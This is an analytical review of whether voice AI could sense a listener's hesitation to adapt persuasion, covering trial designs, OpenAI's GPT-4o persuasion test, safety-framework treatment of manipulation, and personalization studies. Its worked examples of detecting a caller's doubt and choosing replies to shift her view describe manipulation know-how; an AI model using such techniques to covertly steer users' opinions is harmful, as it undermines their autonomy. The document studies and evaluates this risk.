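# Real-time sensing of a listener's emotion as a means of adaptive persuasion

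## How a voice system could use emotion to persuade

Adaptive persuasion means changing the arguments, their order or the manner of a conversation as the other person reacts. Good salespeople and canvassers do this partly by listening for signs such as a sigh or a hesitation. Voice software could attempt the same. It combines a large language model, a program trained on text that composes the replies, with some means of listening and speaking. The sound it picks up contains vocal cues, which are properties of speech other than the words, such as pitch, loudness, speed, pauses and hesitation. Emotion sensing means inferring a speaker's state, including doubt, from these cues. It is unclear whether this makes a system more persuasive than one that only reads text, and the question is hard to test.

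Suppose a resident phones an automated line about a proposed charge for driving into the city centre. The system explains that the money would pay for more buses and asks whether that seems fair. The caller pauses for more than a second, then quietly says, "I suppose so." A system that receives only the words could easily log this as agreement and ask for her signature, whereas one that also receives the audio could treat the pause and quiet voice as signs that she may be unconvinced, and ask why.

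A pause before a reply can signal reluctance. *Never Say No … How the Brain Interprets the Pregnant Pause in Conversation* (Bögels, Kendrick and Levinson, 2015) puts the average gap before a reply at 200 to 300 milliseconds across languages. It cites a study of English requests, offers and invitations in which refusals became more common than acceptances once the gap reached about 700 milliseconds. It also cites experiments in which listeners judged a "yeah" or "sure" less willing when it followed a longer silence. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* reports that late acceptances also tend to be qualified, as in "Yes, but…".

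A pause can mean other things, though. Bögels and colleagues note that people also hesitate when they are unsure of a fact, and before they lie. The other vocal cues don't resolve the ambiguity. *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker* found that very similar patterns of pitch, loudness and duration affected how certain and how honest a speaker sounded. On a phone line, the pause may just be network delay.

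The words "I suppose so" are already a hedge, too, and a capable language model may catch it from the text. What the voice contributes is whatever remains after the words have done their work. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, gives this remainder a formula, the acoustic surplus:

ΔI = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

A is the audio, T is the transcript, and Y is the outcome to predict, in this case whether the caller agrees. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The surplus is probably close to zero for "yes, where do I sign?" but could be large for a bare "sure".

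### From a pause to a reply

To make use of the pause, the system has to capture the vocal cues, infer a state, choose a response, deliver it and observe the reaction, which then feeds the next round. Schuchert and Holz (2026), in *Aura*, built a system that runs this kind of loop, although it watches faces through a webcam instead of listening to voices, and they designed it to explain things, not to persuade. One part of the software turns the video into probabilities for seven facial expressions and maps those onto four states: engaged, confused, frustrated and bored. It smooths the result so that a blink does not set anything off. Another part keeps a running probability for each state, updates it with every observation and picks the action with the highest expected value:

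a* = arg maxₐ Σₛ b(s) · Q(s, a)

The term b(s) is the current probability of state s, and Q(s, a) is the long-run value of taking action a in that state.

Invented numbers can illustrate how this works in the phone call, assuming the caller either doubts or agrees. Answering a likely objection scores 5 if she doubts and −2 if she already agrees, since it reopens a settled point. Asking for the signature scores −3 if she doubts and 4 if she agrees. At a 60% probability of doubt, answering the objection has an expected score of 2.2 and asking for the signature −0.2, so the system answers the objection. At 30%, the scores are 0.1 and 1.9, so it asks for the signature. The choice switches at about 43%. Emotion sensing affects the conversation only when it moves the estimate across that threshold, so a cue that raises the probability of doubt from 10% to 30% doesn't change what the system says.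 The formula is also an approximation that gives no credit for learning more about the caller, which would matter to a persuader because a question like "What bothers you about it?" is useful mainly for the answer it gets.

*Aura* adapts delivery by switching small add-on sets of weights in and out of the language model, so that the reply becomes simpler, shorter or richer in examples. Each switch takes under 10 milliseconds and happens only between sentences. A three-second waiting period keeps the system from switching rapidly back and forth between styles.

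Observing the reaction is harder for a persuader than for a tutor. Schuchert and Holz set the values in their formula to favour engagement. A persuasive system would need values tied to changes of mind, and callers do not say when their minds change. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tracked these changes by asking participants to rate their agreement from 0 to 100 after every message. Outside a laboratory, the system would have to judge its last reply by the same ambiguous cues it had used to choose that reply, so a sensing error could distort both the choice and the judgement.

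### What reaches the language model

Whether a system can begin this loop depends on its design. In a transcript-based voice system, as OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* describes, one component turns speech into text, a language model works on the text, and another component reads the answer aloud. Only text passes between these stages, as *TASTE2* (2026) points out, so emotion, speaking rate and prosody (the melody and rhythm of speech) cannot influence the model. In the example, the model would receive the three words but not the silence before them.

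Developers can work around this by running a timer or a separate emotion classifier on the recording and writing the result into the text, for instance as a note that the caller answered quietly after 1.2 seconds. The language model then has only the cues that somebody thought to measure.

A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio directly, so it need not lose vocal cues in transcription. In GPT-4o, for example, the same neural network processes all inputs and outputs, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). Mixed designs also exist. *FireRedChat* (2025) describes a "semi-cascaded" design in which an audio model takes in the speech and a separate synthesizer produces the spoken reply. In OpenAI's GPT-Live design, a live voice model handles the spoken exchange and delegates reasoning to a separate backend. The caller's hesitation can affect arguments composed by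 the backend only if the live model passes on some description of it.

A model that receives audio does not necessarily use the vocal cues in it. The models in *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) all registered speaking style strongly at the listening stage but often failed to use it. In *ParaS2S*, Yang, Tu and colleagues (2025) found that existing speech-to-speech models responded to vocal cues no better than chained systems. Billa found that the literal transcript emerges within some of these models, which then work largely from it. An experimenter who replaces a transcript with audio therefore cannot assume that the model is using the emotion in the voice.

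### Profile, words and voice

Discussions of persuasive AI often conflate several ways of fitting a message to a person. Personalization uses facts about someone, usually known before the conversation starts. If the city's records show that the caller is 68, the system might open with the new bus route to the hospital. Adaptation to words happens during the call. When she mentions that her daughter drives to night shifts, the system brings up the exemption after 8 p.m. Adaptation to voice responds to how she says something, so her "I suppose so" would get a different reply if she said it briskly.

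Some evidence suggests that adapting to a person's words helps to persuade them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a conversation with GPT-4o moved people's attitudes 2.94 percentage points (pp) further than a fixed message written by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the advantage was 3.60 pp. Adaptation may not explain all of this advantage, because the conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes and may also have held attention longer and conveyed more material. The participants typed, so none of the gain came from their voices.

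The categories overlap once a model has the recording. Voices carry information about age, sex and social status, according to a psychology review, *Paralinguistic Features Communicated through Voice can Affect Appraisals of Confidence* (Guyer, Briñol and colleagues, 2021). A speech-to-speech model could personalize its persuasion without sensing any emotion, by guessing from the voice that the caller is elderly and choosing the hospital argument.

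The effect of sensing a listener's emotion is also easy to confuse with the effect of the system's own voice. Much of the research on voice and persuasion is about the persuader's delivery. Guyer and colleagues describe experiments in which digitally lowering a speaker's pitch, rather than raising it, made the speaker sound more confident and persuade more. In *The Sound of Persuasion*, 4,300 people spoke by phone with AI agents that all followed the same prompt but were randomly assigned a male- or female-sounding voice. The choice of voice made no overall difference to persuasion, although female-sounding agents were penalized when they argued positions at odds with gender stereotypes. Neither result shows what a system gains by hearing the listener. If a product slows down and softens its tone when the caller hesitates, researchers can't tell from its results whether the listening or the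 delivery persuaded the caller. A semi-cascaded design helps separate the two because an experimenter can change the listening component without changing the synthesizer.

### Measuring a persuasive effect

The persuasive effect is the difference in attitude or behaviour between people who had the persuasive conversation and a control group. Say 200 people rate the city-centre charge from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favour) and are randomly split into two groups of 100, each with a starting average of 40. One group talks with a system that argues for the charge, and its average rises to 52. The other talks with the same system about whether dogs make better pets than cats, and its average rises to 43. The first group rose by 12 points but would probably have risen by 3 anyway, so the persuasive effect is 9 points.

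Ratings drift without persuasion for several reasons. People reconsider when they see a question a second time, and someone who hastily answered 95 will tend to choose a more moderate number. This drift is a particular problem in designs like that of Moore and colleagues, whose system always argued against the participant's starting side, because a drift toward the middle looks the same as successful persuasion. Their control participants discussed an unrelated topic. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) likewise had its control group talk with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) had its control group record a short statement of their own views without an AI, which controls for the effect of thinking the issue through aloud but not for any effect of talking to a machine.

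The choice of which outcome to measure matters as much as the choice of control. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour across 15 experimental conditions. A system that senses doubt might therefore raise ratings of the charge without gaining more signatures, or the reverse.

### A comparison that would isolate sensing

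A trial of emotion sensing itself needs at least four groups, or "arms", besides the control. The effects in the table are invented.

| Arm | What the person does | What the language model receives | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Types and reads | The typed words | 8 pp |
| Transcript | Speaks and listens | A transcript of the speech | 9 pp |
| Audio | Speaks and listens | The full audio | 11 pp |
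| Borrowed signals | Speaks and listens | The person's own words with another speaker's emotion signals | 9 pp |

The 1 pp gap between the text and transcript arms measures the effect of changing the medium. People may say more aloud than they type, they hear a voice, and they cannot skim. Transcription errors have the opposite effect. None of the gap comes from emotion sensing, because the model gets only words in both arms.

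Moving from transcript to audio adds 2 pp, but emotion may not be the cause, because the audio also contains the caller's age and accent, and words that the transcriber got wrong. The borrowed-signals arm tests whether the gain depends on the listener's own emotions. Its model gets the usual kind and amount of emotional information, but from someone else, ideally a person at the same point in a conversation on the same topic. If the effect then falls back to 9 pp, the benefit depended on reading this particular listener correctly. If it stays at 11 pp, the gain has another explanation, perhaps a generally more solicitous style that any emotional input triggers.

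Suppose instead that the transcript and audio arms both reached 9 pp and the borrowed-signals arm only 7 pp. Audio would beat borrowed signals by 2 pp, but only because the wrong signals did harm, as when a system soothes a cheerful caller. Correct sensing would have added nothing over the transcript. Without the transcript arm, this harm could be mistaken for a benefit of correct sensing.

Building the borrowed-signals arm is the difficult part. One way is to resynthesize the caller's speech with another person's timing, pitch and loudness while keeping her words and the character of her voice. The audio arm should go through the same processing with her own cues, or the model may react to artefacts of the resynthesis. A cruder method is to give both arms a transcript with emotion labels, using the caller's true labels in one arm and another person's in the other. This loses the finer cues,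 but the comparison is easier to trust.

All four arms also need the same underlying language model. Otherwise, an advantage that comes from better reasoning may be credited to the use of audio. Billa measured how far this can distort results by comparing speech models with transcript-based chains. On a test of common-sense questions, agreement between one speech model, Ultravox, and a chain rose from 0.65 to 0.78 once both used the same language model. On this scale, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Much of the apparent difference between processing speech and processing transcripts had therefore come from the language models.

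Keeping the system's voice constant across the spoken arms prevents expressive speech from affecting the result, but it also means that sensing can change only the system's words. If most of the benefit of noticing doubt comes from answering in a gentler tone, this experiment would miss it. Two more arms with expressive speech, one using true signals and the other borrowed signals, would show how much it missed.

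No published experiment appears to have run the full comparison, and one obstacle is the number of participants required. If individual changes in rating have a standard deviation of 20 points, an experiment needs roughly 1,570 people in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 percentage points at the usual 5% significance level. Moore and colleagues had 24 people in their audio condition, which corresponds to the transcript arm because participants' speech was transcribed before the language model received it.

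## OpenAI's test of GPT-4o's persuasive voice

In 2024 OpenAI tested whether GPT-4o could shift people's party preferences by talking to them. OpenAI has since made its GPT-Live models the default for voice conversations, so the results are from an outdated system. The experiment still matters because a developer measured a speech-to-speech model's effect on people's opinions and compared it with that of human speakers.

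OpenAI ran the test under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to need special safeguards. At the time, the framework covered four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion. OpenAI rated each as low, medium, high or critical, and would release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was medium or below. Persuasion was the only risk it tested on audio as well as text.

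### The experiment

More than 3,800 people took part, all from US states with safe Senate races. OpenAI counted a race as safe only if three forecasters (the Cook Political Report, Inside Elections and Sabato's Crystal Ball) all rated it "Likely", "Solid" or "Safe". Limiting the experiment to these states presumably reduced the chance that testing persuasion on party preference would influence a close race a few months later.

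OpenAI compared GPT-4o with a human speaker in two formats, a recorded audio clip and a conversation with several turns. It measured participants' hypothetical party preferences immediately afterwards and again one week later. After the second survey, participants heard clips supporting the opposite side, which were meant to undo any lasting influence.

| Persuader and format | Immediate effect | Effect after one week |
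|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, conversation | 5.74% | 0.82% |
| Human, conversation | 8.85% | 1.78% |
| GPT-4o, audio clip | 6.08% | −0.72% |
| Human, audio clip | 7.82% | 1.19% |

GPT-4o's conversations had 65% of the persuasive effect of human conversations, and its clips had 78% of the effect of human clips. A week later, about 14% of the immediate effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained, compared with 20% for human conversations.

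Human speakers did 1.03 points better in conversation than in a recording, while GPT-4o did 0.34 points worse. These differences are too small to show that the model gained nothing from being able to listen and respond. OpenAI's written account gives neither margins of error nor the number of people in each group. Suppose the participants were split evenly between the four treatments and a control group, and that individual changes had a standard deviation of 20 points, as in the earlier calculation of sample sizes. A gap between two groups would then have to exceed about 2 points to be distinguishable from chance.

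Besides the chance to respond, the two formats differ in how they use the time. A clip can present a prepared case from start to finish, but in a conversation the participant takes up some of the time and may change the subject. It is hard to say what a conversation should have added without knowing the length and content of the clips and conversations.

### Why the voice and text ratings are not comparable

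Using preregistered thresholds, OpenAI rated GPT-4o's voice as low risk for persuasion and its text as marginally medium. OpenAI based the overall rating on the highest category, so the text result alone made GPT-4o a medium-risk model. The voice and text tests differed in almost every respect, so their ratings are not good evidence that GPT-4o was less persuasive aloud than in writing.

In the text test, participants read articles by GPT-4o or chatted with it about political topics, including abortion, immigration and the minimum wage. OpenAI compared the effects with those of articles by professional human writers. GPT-4o was more persuasive than the human articles in three of twelve comparisons, but not overall. For the voice test, OpenAI measured party preference instead of opinions on issues, added the survey a week later and replaced the written articles with human speech.

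The choice of human baseline can change how persuasive a model appears. OpenAI compared GPT-4o's text chatbot with articles, which could not answer a reader's objections. It compared the model's spoken conversations with live human conversation, which had the largest effect in the voice experiment. If OpenAI had compared them with the human audio clip instead, their effect would have been 73% of the human effect rather than 65%, even though they would have persuaded listeners no more than before.

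The outcomes are not interchangeable either. Someone may revise their view of the minimum wage without changing which party they prefer.

### Whether GPT-4o used the listener's voice

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of emotion sensing. Everyone who conversed with GPT-4o spoke to a version that could receive audio. No group spoke to the same model with the vocal cues removed, as the transcript arm of the four-arm comparison would require. The 5.74% figure therefore combines any benefit of changing the argument when a participant sounded doubtful with the benefit of responding to the participant's words.

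The comparison with human conversations cannot separate the two, because the human partners could hear tone as well. They may have done better because they noticed doubt more quickly, because they had better arguments, or because participants were more willing to listen to a person.

It is unclear whether GPT-4o used vocal cues. OpenAI asked its red teamers, outside testers who look for harmful behaviour before release, to explore "emotional perception" along with many other subjects, but published no score for it. Most of its other audio evaluations were text tests whose prompts OpenAI converted to speech with Voice Engine, its own speech generator.

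OpenAI acknowledges that this synthetic speech may not represent what users say to the model. It may miss differences in intonation and emotional tone, as well as background noise and people talking over each other. A synthesizer reading "I suppose so" will probably leave out the pause and the drop in volume that made the caller in the earlier example sound unconvinced. In most of these tests, OpenAI also scored only the words of the replies, so a gentle reply to a distressed speaker would have received the same score as a brisk one with the same wording.

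The persuasion experiment involved live participants and does not share this limitation. But neither it nor the other evaluations provide evidence that GPT-4o could recognize doubt or irritation and act on it. OpenAI tested the model on 27 English voice samples from speakers in a wide range of countries, and it performed marginally but not significantly worse than on the company's standard voices. That test varied the speakers and did not examine whether the model could tell a confident "yes" from a reluctant one.

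Some red teamers also suspected that false information might persuade more people when GPT-4o spoke it aloud, especially if instructed to sound emotional or emphatic. OpenAI responded by citing the low rating from the persuasion experiment. However, OpenAI does not say whether GPT-4o spoke emotionally in that experiment, so the result may not address their concern. The red teamers were concerned with how GPT-4o spoke, not with what it could sense in the listener.

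### OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its framework

OpenAI stopped rating persuasion in April 2025. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would instead handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as influence operations. These measures restrict what people do with a model, but none sets a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI must add safeguards or delay a release.

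Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route to harm, the capability must be measurable, and the harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm must also be newly possible because of advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria and removed it from the framework, without placing it among the "research categories" for risks the company does not yet know how to measure.

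OpenAI does not specify which criteria persuasion fails to meet. It is plausibly the last one, and the GPT-4o experiment gives some support for this, because most of the effect had faded within a week. But an effect that fades may still be harmful, since a campaign that phones voters the day before an election needs the change to last only until they vote.

OpenAI also dropped the "low" and "medium" levels from the new framework, saying they had played no operational role in its work. Both of GPT-4o's persuasion ratings had used these levels.

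Critics objected to the removal. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi accepts that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion but argues that OpenAI has to as well. The original framework reserved its critical rating for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. GPT-4o was far below that level, so the disagreement is mostly about whether to keep watching for a much stronger persuader. Shyam Krishna, a policy researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its own usage rules. He said AI's ability to persuade in politics is still contested.

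OpenAI has since covered persuasion again in part, under the name "harmful manipulation", in a separate document called the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI wrote it to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists harmful manipulation among the most serious risks from advanced models and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. It describes three tiers of increasing capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". OpenAI believes that monitoring a model after release may address this risk better than testing it beforehand.

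Monitoring can reveal a coordinated campaign that no laboratory experiment would have anticipated, but it is much less useful for measuring how persuasive a voice system is. Call records might show that thousands of people heard the same political message. Without a control group, however, OpenAI could not tell how many of them changed their minds because of it, or whether the system's ability to detect doubt in their voices made any difference.

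### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction. In September, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, meaning a point at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. A model would reach this level if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings over the course of interactions with it, to a degree that could reasonably be expected to cause further harm on a severe scale. When a model reaches a relevant level, the company reviews the case for its safety before releasing it.

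This definition applies to voice systems as well as text chatbots, since it concerns the change in people and the resulting harm. But it doesn't require a separate measurement for speech, and the published wording gives no number for a "substantial" change. In Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), a representative said the company had developed a new set of evaluations for manipulation, including some with human participants.

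In April 2026, the company added "tracked capability levels" in certain domains to catch less extreme risks earlier, according to an update by Flynn and colleagues. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* still classes harmful manipulation as a form of misuse, along with weapons and cyberattacks.

### Documentation for later voice models

Developers have released much more capable voice models since GPT-4o, but the 2026 safety documentation for OpenAI's GPT-Live and for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and Gemini 3.5 Audio models includes no persuasion test with spoken input. This finding covers only those documents, and not the card for GPT-Live-1.1, a successor listed on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page.

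Gemini 3.1 Flash Live is a conversational model that takes audio and replies in speech. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026) reports how well it reasons about recordings, handles speakers who correct themselves mid-sentence and carries out travel-booking tasks. For the travel tasks, the company again converted written prompts into synthetic speech. It did not report a separate test of whether the model reached any critical capability level. It inferred that Flash Live was unlikely to reach one because Gemini 3.1 Pro, a more capable model, had not done so in its own evaluation.

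That inference is reasonable for a risk such as weapons design, where a model with less knowledge and weaker reasoning should be less dangerous. It is weaker for persuasion, because a voice model could reason less well than a larger text model and still have an advantage with a hesitant listener, if hearing hesitation helps. Whether it helps is an open question that cannot be settled from a model's general capability.

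Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) also relies on evaluations of other models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The missing test is less surprising here because the Audio models translate and transcribe speech. A developer might still use one as the listening component of a persuasive system.

GPT-Live is the most relevant of the three because OpenAI designed it to listen and respond continuously. It can follow pauses, interruptions and changes of pace while the user is still speaking. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes new safety tests for voice. Some use recordings from users who had agreed to share them, which is an improvement on purely synthetic speech. But OpenAI transcribed the recordings before generating the replies, and the card doesn't make clear whether the model heard the original audio or received only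 the text. If it received only the text, its performance doesn't show how it reacts to tone.

One of these tests concerns emotional reliance on the model and scores the safety of its replies to difficult prompts. GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 and its predecessor 0.88, a difference that was not statistically significant. OpenAI did not measure whether the replies changed anyone's opinions. Its red teamers also tried to use the model for scams and manipulation, but the company published no separate result for those attempts. Its Safety Advisory Group then judged that neither version of GPT-Live, without help from another model, could plausibly reach the "high" level in any category the framework tracks. The framework had not tracked persuasion for more than a year.

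## Personal information in debates with language models

Researchers can use text models alone to test whether a machine persuades better when it has more information about its listener. Several teams have compared a text model given facts about the person it was addressing, such as age and politics, with the same model without those facts. These comparisons resemble the earlier one between the transcript and audio arms, except that the added information is a profile instead of vocal cues.

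### The GPT-4 debate experiment

For *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues arranged short written debates for 900 people in the United States, recruited through the paid research platform Prolific. Each participant first filled in a survey on gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. A web platform then matched them with another participant or GPT-4, gave them one of 30 topics, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, and assigned them a side at random.

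Participants had four minutes to make their case, three to answer their opponent and three to conclude. GPT-4 had to keep to one or two sentences at each stage. In half the conditions, the opponent received the participant's survey answers, and the researchers told GPT-4 to "astutely use this information" in its arguments.

Before and after the debate, participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5. The researchers flipped some of these scores so that a higher number always meant a view closer to the opponent's side. For example, if someone assigned to argue for uniforms went from 4 to 3 in agreement, this counted as a move from 2 to 3. A statistical model estimated the odds of finishing above any given point on this scale, taking the starting score into account. The baseline was a debate between two people who were given no personal information about each other.

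| Opponent | Change in odds compared with the baseline | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal information | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without it | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal information | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

The 81.2% is an increase in the odds of persuading someone, not in the probability. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Suppose that 30% of people who debate a human finish at 4 or 5 on the flipped scale. The odds are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. Raising them by 81.2% gives 0.78, which corresponds to a probability of 43.7%, a rise of 13.7 percentage points, or 46% of the starting value. If the starting probability is 80%, the same increase in odds raises it to only 87.9%, a gain of 7.9 points, or 10%.

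Salvi and colleagues also report that GPT-4 with personal information was more persuasive than a human in 64.4% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. This is the same result as the odds of 1.812 to 1, expressed as a probability.

Neither figure shows how far opinions moved. The researchers estimated that with a simpler analysis, which they consider less suitable for a five-point scale. Personalized GPT-4 had an advantage of 0.36 points over the human baseline, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.60. That equals 9 points on a 0–100 scale. This isn't a persuasive effect in the sense used so far, because the comparison group also had a debate. In every condition except personalized GPT-4, participants tended to move toward the side they had been told to argue. Part of the 9 points may therefore reflect personalized GPT-4 preventing people from talking themselves into their assigned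 position.

Participants recognized GPT-4 as an AI in about three out of four debates, and those who thought they were facing an AI moved further toward their opponent's position. That could have inflated GPT-4's results if people find it easier to concede to a machine. But adjusting for what participants believed about their opponent only reduced the advantage of personalized GPT-4 over humans from 81.2% to 70.2%.

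### What the correction changed

A separate comparison, between GPT-4 with and without personal information, measures the effect of personalization. The original article reported a statistically significant difference (P = 0.04). The journal's *Author Correction* of September 2026 (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) attributed that figure to a calculation error. The corrected P value is 0.07. Personal information raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6%.

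If GPT-4 brought 30% of people to a rating of 4 or 5 without personal information, the central estimate with personal information would be 38.9%, with an interval from 29.4% to 49.4%. The experiment is therefore compatible with anything from no benefit to a very large one.

The results in the table don't establish that personal information made GPT-4 more persuasive, even though GPT-4 clearly beat the human baseline only when it had that information. One result can be significant and another non-significant without a significant difference between them. The two GPT-4 groups had 150 people each. If the true difference were 48.7%, the experiment would have needed roughly 350 in each for an 80% chance of detecting it.

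In the corrected article, Salvi and colleagues still conclude that GPT-4 used personal information more effectively than humans did. The information was associated with higher odds of persuasion for GPT-4 and lower odds for humans, but neither change is distinguishable from zero. The humans were also at a disadvantage because they had to read a profile and work out how to use it within the same few minutes. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

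The researchers also looked for signs of how GPT-4 had used the personal information, but its word count, tone and analytical style were much the same with and without it. They suggested that GPT-4 had kept its style but raised different issues with different people, and left the mechanism as an open question. Given the correction, there may also have been little difference to explain.

### Larger experiments

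*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* gives a much more precise estimate. Its three experiments had 76,977 participants in the UK and randomized whether the system received personal information. The simplest method added the participant's starting score on the issue and their written explanation of it to the model's instructions. The researchers also trained some models on past conversations, about half of which came with personal details.

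A third method used a reward model, a separate model that scores possible replies. At each turn, the main model drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would change the participant's mind most. In the personalized version, it also received the participant's views and details such as age, education, party, political knowledge and trust in AI.

Across all methods, personal information added 0.43 pp, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.64. The persuasive effect without it was 8.5 pp, so personalization made the systems about 5% more persuasive. The eleven separate estimates behind this average ranged from −0.20 to +0.94 pp. Other changes to the systems mattered more:

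| Change | Added persuasive effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.43 pp | 0.22 to 0.64 |
| Ten times more computation in training | 1.59 pp | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of only "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 pp | 1.84 to 2.75 |
| Reward model choosing each reply, in open-source models | 2.32 pp | 1.89 to 2.75 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 3.50 pp | 2.91 to 4.09 |

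Two other experiments on political issues found no clear benefit from using personal information. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 participants' details and had it write each of them a tailored message on the spot. The messages persuaded people, but not detectably more than untargeted ones.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared a generic message with customized messages and with interactive exchanges meant to make people think the issue through. All were about equally persuasive, with no clear advantage for customization or interaction. The result for interaction conflicts with *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, in which conversations were about 3 percentage points more persuasive than fixed messages. The null result for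 customization may therefore not be conclusive either, but it agrees with the small effect in the larger study.

The election experiments in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) are harder to use as evidence on personalization. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary in the same journal, describes the main experiment. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump and tailored its case to their stated political preferences. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by around 2 to 3 points on a 0–100 scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. In a related experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, the effect reached double digits.

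Those figures measure the effect of the whole conversation, not of the tailoring alone. Lin and colleagues also analysed which strategies were associated with greater persuasion. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, a referee of a draft on the American experiments noted that the evidence for particular strategies, including personalized responses, was correlational. A chatbot can tailor its reply more closely to people who write long, candid answers, and such people may be easier to persuade anyway.

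Some results do favour personalization. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write messages to match people's psychological profiles. Across seven sub-studies with 1,788 participants, the matched messages had significantly more influence than unmatched ones. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts accept that their own experiment doesn't rule this out, noting that they tested one model with one way of instructing it and that their result may be a lower bound on what such models can do.

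### Why the results may differ

Some of the disagreement may be due to chance. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, as in the earlier examples, a gain of 0.43 pp corresponds very roughly to a 4% rise in odds. This is far below the 48.7% that Salvi and colleagues estimated, but it falls within their interval, so the debate experiment is too small to contradict *The Levers of Political Persuasion*. A reader who saw only the 48.7% would expect much too large an effect.

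The debates may also have favoured personalization because GPT-4's responses were so short. It wrote one or two sentences at each of three stages, so it could make only a few points, and a profile could help it choose them. In the longer UK conversations, a model could present several arguments and was likely to include the one that mattered to a particular person, even without knowing anything about them.

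The participants also differed in what they revealed. The debaters argued for an assigned side, so much of what they wrote may not have reflected their own opinions. If a 60-year-old Republican was assigned to defend school uniforms, for example, her profile could give GPT-4 information about her that was missing from her arguments. The UK participants gave their own opinions, so someone who objected to a policy because of its cost could write that, and the objection would then also be available to a model without personal information.

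The studies also used different kinds of personal information. Matz and colleagues matched messages to psychological profiles, whereas Hackenburg and Margetts used demographic attributes. The UK experiments used political views, demographics and attitudes to the issue, but not personality. Personality may be more useful than any of these. Salvi and colleagues expected it to have stronger effects but did not test this.

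### From traits to momentary states

A profile is stable and usually accurate, but doubt or irritation may last only a few seconds, and the system has to guess them from the voice. The modest benefit of personalization is therefore only indirect evidence about emotion sensing.

In both cases, information about a listener helps only if it would change the best reply. The researchers behind *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* make this point about personalization, which depends on people responding differently to different messages. They read their small effect as evidence that those differences are small. The greatest possible gain from the information can be written as:

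G = Σₛ P(s) · maxₐ e(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ P(s) · e(a, s)

Here s is the listener's trait or state, P(s) is how common it is, and e(a, s) is the persuasive effect of reply a on a listener with that trait or state. The formula is the average effect of giving each listener their best reply, minus the effect of giving everyone the best single reply.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of the callers in the phone call about the city-centre charge are over 65. An argument about buses moves older callers by 10 pp and younger ones by 8 pp, while an argument about exemptions moves older callers by 8 pp and younger ones by 10 pp. Using either argument on everyone moves callers by 9 pp on average. Matching the argument to the caller's age moves them by 10 pp, so an accurate profile adds 1 pp.

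Now suppose half of the callers are doubtful and half are irritated. Answering an objection moves a doubtful caller by 14 pp and an irritated one by 4 pp, while keeping the call short moves a doubtful caller by 4 pp and an irritated one by 14 pp. Using either approach on everyone again yields 9 pp, but perfect knowledge of each caller's state would yield 14 pp. If the system guesses correctly 60% of the time, it gets 0.6 × 14 + 0.4 × 4 = 10 pp. In this example, perfect knowledge of the state adds 5 pp, five times as much as knowing age, but sensing it with 60% accuracy adds only 1 pp, the same as age.

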